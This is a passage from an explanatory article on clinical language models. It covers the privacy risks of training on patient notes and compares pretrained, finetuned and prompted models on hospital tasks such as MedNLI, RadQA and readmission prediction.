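Following the 2021 advice therefore removes the most direct danger. If no names appear in the training notes, the model cannot link a name to a diagnosis through them. The model could still reproduce a passage, and a reader could recognise the patient from a job, a town or an unusual illness. Ronaghi and colleagues raise this possibility and add that deidentification tools work less well for some demographic groups than for others. They leave repeating their tests on deidentified notes to future work, which would be the most direct test of the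 advice.

### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy replaces trust in deidentification with a mathematical guarantee. Training limits how far any one example can change the model's weights and adds random noise to each update, so the same finished model would be almost as likely to result without that example. A number called epsilon limits how much that likelihood can differ, and a smaller epsilon gives a stricter guarantee. When Jagannatha and colleagues trained BERT on MIMIC with epsilon below 1, accuracy fell sharply. The models gave hidden words in clinical text a typical probability of 0.4% or less, compared with 3% for a BERT that had never trained on the notes and 55% for one trained on them without noise. With much less noise, the probability rose to about 31%, but epsilon was then around 10,000, which guarantees practically nothing. That model still leaked little under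 their attacks, but those attacks did not use a reference model.

### Sharing models with approved researchers

Most people who built these models have restricted who can download them. Lehman and colleagues put their 2021 models on PhysioNet, which hosts MIMIC, for researchers who qualify for access to the notes. Lehman and his 2023 co-authors also shared their models only with credentialed researchers. The University of Florida had withheld its largest clinical model.

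This works well for models trained on MIMIC. Anyone approved to download one can also read the notes it was trained on, so a memorized passage reveals nothing new to them, and the agreement they signed still binds them. It works less well for a hospital that trains a model on its own identifiable notes, because outside researchers have no right to read those notes and a signed agreement would not stop the model from reproducing them.

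## Does a hospital need a specialised clinical model?

In 2023, small models pretrained on clinical notes and finetuned for each task beat prompted GPT-3 at reading hospital notes, sometimes by a wide margin. Later studies suggest the finetuning matters more than the clinical pretraining. A general model can do well without either when the answer is written in the note. But general models have mostly done poorly at predicting events such as a patient's return to hospital within a month.

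### Three options and their drawbacks

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compares pretraining a model on clinical notes, finetuning a general one and prompting a very large commercial one. These options differ in cost and privacy, and they also have practical drawbacks. A hospital that finetunes a general model may have to do so again when staff change how they write notes, and finetuning takes more equipment and expertise as models grow. Prompting needs few or no labelled examples, but the model may make up plausible facts.

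Having to send notes to an outside company had already limited research on prompting. OpenAI used to store everything users entered as training data. This broke MIMIC's data use agreement, so an earlier team could test GPT-3 on only a few clinical tasks. By January 2023, researchers could use OpenAI's models through a Microsoft service certified for HIPAA, but ChatGPT was not yet available that way, so Lehman and his co-authors left it out.

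### Twelve models on three tasks

All three tasks use notes from MIMIC. In MedNLI, the model classifies whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note, contradicts it or does neither. One note describes a newborn who "emerged vigorous with Apgar of 7 and 8" (Apgar scores rate a newborn's condition out of ten), so the statement that she had low scores is a contradiction. In RadQA, the model answers a doctor's question by picking out a passage from a radiology report. In CLIP, it marks the sentences of a discharge summary that contain follow-up information, using seven labels such as "appointment" and "medication".

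The 12 models ranged from 220 million to 175 billion parameters. Lehman and his co-authors pretrained three of them on MIMIC's notes, using the design of T5, a general model from Google. They finetuned ten models on each task and prompted the other two, GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL, after trying 10 to 20 prompts. These are the scores of nine of the models:

| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining text | MedNLI (accuracy) | RadQA (F1) | CLIP (macro F1) |
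|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Medical articles, some notes | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.707 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | Clinical notes | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.690 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.677 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Clinical notes | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | General | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Medical articles | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.666 |
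| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, prompted | 11 billion | General | 0.808 | 0.602 | 0.178 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 0.805 | 0.619 | 0.146 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong answers. On RadQA it measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and on CLIP it is an average over the seven labels.

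The two best models have about a ninth of T5-XL's parameters. Part of their lead over GPT-3 came from finetuning. On MedNLI, finetuned RoBERTa beat GPT-3 by 4.7 percentage points without any clinical pretraining. BioClinRoBERTa, which has the same basic architecture as RoBERTa, scored 4.8 points higher than RoBERTa.

A model that knows more medicine is also not necessarily better at reading clinical notes. PubMedGPT scored 10 points higher than GatorTron on the US medical licensing exam but lower on MedNLI and RadQA, which test understanding of text from patient records.

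Prompting won in one case, when the researchers finetuned the small clinical models on only 1% of RadQA's training data, or 49 questions with their answers. GPT-3 and Flan-T5-XXL, the prompted models, had already learned to answer other kinds of questions. With 5% of the data, GatorTron was ahead again. On CLIP, five discharge summaries were enough for every finetuned model to beat the prompted ones.

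The very low CLIP scores are partly due to how the dataset is labelled. It breaks summaries into fragments and gives a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" the label of the sentence below it. A model can learn that rule from examples but would be unlikely to guess it from a prompt.

### When does a small model pay for itself?

Clinical-T5-Large did about as well as T5-XL with a quarter of the parameters, so it is cheaper to run. But a hospital would first have to pay to pretrain it, while anyone can download T5-XL. Lehman and his co-authors calculated how many notes the hospital would have to process before the savings covered the cost of pretraining.

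Training a model with $P$ parameters on $T$ tokens takes about $6PT$ arithmetic operations, and running it on $T$ tokens takes about $2PT$. Leaving out finetuning, the two models cost the same when

$$6P_{\text{clin}}T_{\text{train}} + 2P_{\text{clin}}T_{\text{run}} = 2P_{\text{gen}}T_{\text{run}}$$

Clinical-T5-Large has 0.77 billion parameters and trained on 38 billion tokens, and T5-XL has 3 billion parameters. Solving for the number of tokens the hospital has to process gives

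$$T_{\text{run}} = \frac{3P_{\text{clin}}T_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{clin}}} = \frac{3 \times 0.77 \times 38}{3 - 0.77} \approx 39 \text{ billion}$$

The paper's figure is about 40 billion. T5-XL also splits clinical text into about 1.12 times as many tokens as the clinical model does, because its vocabulary breaks up medical words that the clinical model treats as single tokens. Allowing for this lowers the figure to about 34 billion.

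Lehman and his co-authors estimated that University of Florida Health, a large health system, writes about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so the small model would pay for itself in roughly two and a half years, or sooner if it were used for several tasks. But in his thesis, Lehman puts the same system's notes from 2011 to 2021 at about 80 billion tokens in total. At that average rate, the model would take closer to five years to pay for itself.

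(The preprint also lists the computing that went into each model. Its figures for the general-text training of T5-Large and T5-XL leave out the factor of 6. The error does not affect the break-even sum, which treats T5-XL's pretraining as free.)

By the same formula, pretraining BioClinRoBERTa, the best model in the test, took about 25 times as much computing as pretraining Clinical-T5-Large. A hospital that repeated this pretraining would have to process about 820 billion tokens before it used less computing overall than it would with T5-XL. At 15 billion tokens a year, that is more than 50 years of notes. Downloading a small clinical model can therefore make sense even when pretraining one would not.

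### How much of the gain came from clinical notes?

BioClinRoBERTa is weak evidence for pretraining on notes, because it processed 2,037 billion tokens of medical articles and only 65 billion tokens of notes, about 3% of the total. It beat RoBERTa, which was trained on general text with slightly more computing, so the choice of text probably mattered, but much of the improvement may have come from the articles. PubMedGPT was trained only on articles and did worse. However, it has a different architecture, and Lehman and his co-authors accept that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and training text in such comparisons.

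The T5 models allow a fairer comparison because each clinical model has a general counterpart of the same design and size. Clinical-T5-Large beat T5-Large by 2.3 points on MedNLI, 4.5 on RadQA and 3.4 on CLIP. But Clinical-T5-Large was trained on MIMIC's notes, and all three tasks come from MIMIC. A hospital would have the same advantage if it pretrained a model on its own notes, but might not if it downloaded a model trained elsewhere.

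In *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?*, Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) compared clinical T5 models with general T5 models that had also been trained to follow instructions, which the 2023 paper had left out of its finetuning tests. The clinical models were only marginally better, and they did worse on clinical text from settings unlike those in their training data.

The 2023 tests also used short passages and did not ask the models to write anything. A hospital might want a summary of a patient's whole record, which requires a model to read a long text and write. In his thesis, Lehman still advises hospitals to prefer finetuned models, but he says a large general model such as GPT-4 may be necessary for tasks that need a lot of reasoning or involve many kinds of request. Even then, he suggests moving away from closed commercial models quickly, for example by training a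 replacement on the corrections doctors make to drafts of discharge summaries.

### Models that take instructions from doctors

A hospital cannot finetune a model for every question a doctor might ask, but doctors can write instructions for a model instead. To study this, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi, Wallace and colleagues hired 20 medical professionals to write instructions for 16 tasks on real clinical notes (*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, 2024). They excluded people who wrote poor instructions or did not finish, which left 12. Ten tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had asthma or would die in hospital, and six involved extracting items such as the drugs in a note.

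The team gave the instructions to seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three were clinical models (Asclepius, Clinical Camel and MedAlpaca), and the other four were general models, including those the clinical ones were built from. None was finetuned for the tasks.

The general models mostly did better than their clinical counterparts, except for Alpaca, which did badly at everything. On the asthma question, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters had an average AUC of 0.908 across the instructions, compared with 0.594 for Clinical Camel, its clinical version. Mistral, a general model with 7 billion parameters, did best on that question, at 0.974.

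Every model's performance depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Scores with the best and worst instructions for the same task differed by up to 0.6 in AUC on the yes-or-no questions and up to 0.4 in F1 on extraction. Ceballos Arroyo, Wallace and their colleagues call the clinical models "especially brittle", though not all three were. At extraction, Clinical Camel could beat Llama 2 with the best instructions but fell far behind with the worst, while Asclepius was among the steadiest models. Experience with language models did not fully explain who wrote good instructions, and some novices consistently did better than experienced users.

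The wording of the instructions also affected how fair the predictions were. With some wordings, Asclepius's AUC for predicting death was up to 0.35 lower for non-White patients than for White patients. That figure is imprecise because the test included only 49 non-White patients.

These results don't contradict the 2023 paper. The clinical models in Wallace's study were trained on synthetic notes, published case reports and similar substitutes, not on large collections of real notes, and Wallace and his co-authors suggest this as a reason for their poor performance. The models also weren't finetuned for each task, unlike every specialised model in the 2023 paper. The study does not cover large commercial models, which might handle varied wording better, but Wallace and his co-authors say cost and privacy may prevent hospitals from using them.

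Other comparisons of medical models with the general models they were built from have also been discouraging. Dada, Koraş and colleagues, in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, tested 12 such pairs on six clinical tasks, and the medical model did worse in 11 of the 12 pairs. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) summed up a similar comparison in their title, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*.

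Medical training doesn't seem to remove the sensitivity to wording either. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) rewrote 1,000 medical exam cases as patients might tell them, keeping the original facts. All 12 open models they tested became less accurate, with 26% more wrong answers on average, and MedGemma, a medical model, had the second-largest drop. The gap halved when a model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary. Because the cases come from exams, the size of the effect on real notes is unknown.

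### Predicting what will happen to patients

The best recent evidence for specialised models comes from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system that built its own. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this family of models, called Lang1, in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They pretrained the models from scratch on web text and 80 billion tokens of the system's own records. They then used notes from 2024 to test how well the models handled five things a hospital might want to predict or estimate.

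Without finetuning, Lang1 was close to useless. These are the AUCs of the version with 1 billion parameters:

| Task | Before finetuning | After finetuning on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Death in hospital | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Length of stay | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Burden of chronic illness | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Refusal by the insurer | 0.43 | 0.87 |

Prompted general models, including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, also did poorly on four of the tasks, with AUCs between 0.37 and 0.72. The exception was predicting death in hospital, where the best of them reached an AUC of 0.94, slightly below the finetuned Lang1.

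To see what the hospital's own notes had added, the team finetuned general models on the same tasks. Lang1 beat them by 0.036 to 0.068 in AUC, a real gain but much smaller than the gain from finetuning. Its lead over general models of similar size was clearest with few labelled examples, a pattern Lehman and his co-authors had also found.

The comparison with the largest finetuned model, which had 70 billion parameters, was uneven. Jiang and colleagues updated all of Lang1's weights but, to save memory, trained only a small set of added weights for the large model. They also cut notes to 512 tokens for finetuning, though the notes for predicting readmission average about 1,000 words. Larger models therefore could not benefit from reading a long record.

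Lang1 transferred better to another hospital than the clinical T5 models had. After finetuning on NYU's notes, it predicted readmissions in MIMIC, whose records come from Boston, with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for a general Llama model of the same size. Training the 1-billion-parameter version took 30 days on 64 GPUs and cost about $180,000. The researchers consider that affordable for a large health system, but it may be too expensive for a small hospital.

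Studies from 2026 found that prompting alone is a poor way to make such predictions. In *ReMedi* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted death for almost every patient, so it correctly identified 99.6% of those who died but only 0.8% of those who survived. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy in predicting deaths from 49% to 68%, but lowered its accuracy in predicting returns to hospital from 63% to 50%. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), prompted models performed far worse than every trained model, and step-by-step reasoning made them worse still.

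Even a very simple trained model can outperform a prompted one. *MedJev* (2026) reports on a prompted model that was better at judging how ill patients were than at predicting how hospitals would run. A basic statistical model that only weighs the words in a record beat it by 0.045 AUC at predicting stays of more than a week.

Pretraining on a hospital's records still seems to help when finetuning follows. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) further trained general models such as Mistral on structured records, not notes. Skipping this stage lowered the AUC on all four tasks. The general Mistral model scored between 0.53 and 0.63 when it was only prompted.

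None of these scores comes from the strongest general models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. There is still reason to expect labelled local examples to help. A discharge note does not record whether the patient will come back or the insurer will refuse to pay, and these outcomes may depend on local conditions that a general model has no information about. When Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 at intervals during pretraining, its reading comprehension kept improving while its predictions stayed near chance.

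The case for a specialised model is weaker when the task is to find a fact already in the note. Mistral scored 0.974 on the asthma question without clinical pretraining or labelled examples.

### Where the notes go

A hospital can legally send its notes to an outside company if the company signs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to protect the information under HIPAA. The notes still leave the hospital, which then depends on the company's security. Lehman adds that the hospital can change the model's behaviour only by changing the prompt, so it may be unable to correct errors or biases that appear in use.

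A hospital can instead run an open general model on its own machines. In 2023, Flan-T5-XXL already ran on a single graphics processor and did about as well as GPT-3 on the three tasks. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model tested in *MedJev* also fits on one processor, since it needs about 18 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The largest open models are harder to fit. DeepSeek R1 needs about 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it would not fit on eight of the 80-gigabyte processors used for Lang1.

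Privacy is therefore no longer a strong argument for a specialised model over a general one. If a hospital only prompts a general model that it runs locally, the notes stay within the hospital and the model's weights don't change, so the weights cannot retain anything about the hospital's patients. Finetuning that model on identifiable notes creates a risk of memorization, as does pretraining a specialised model on them.
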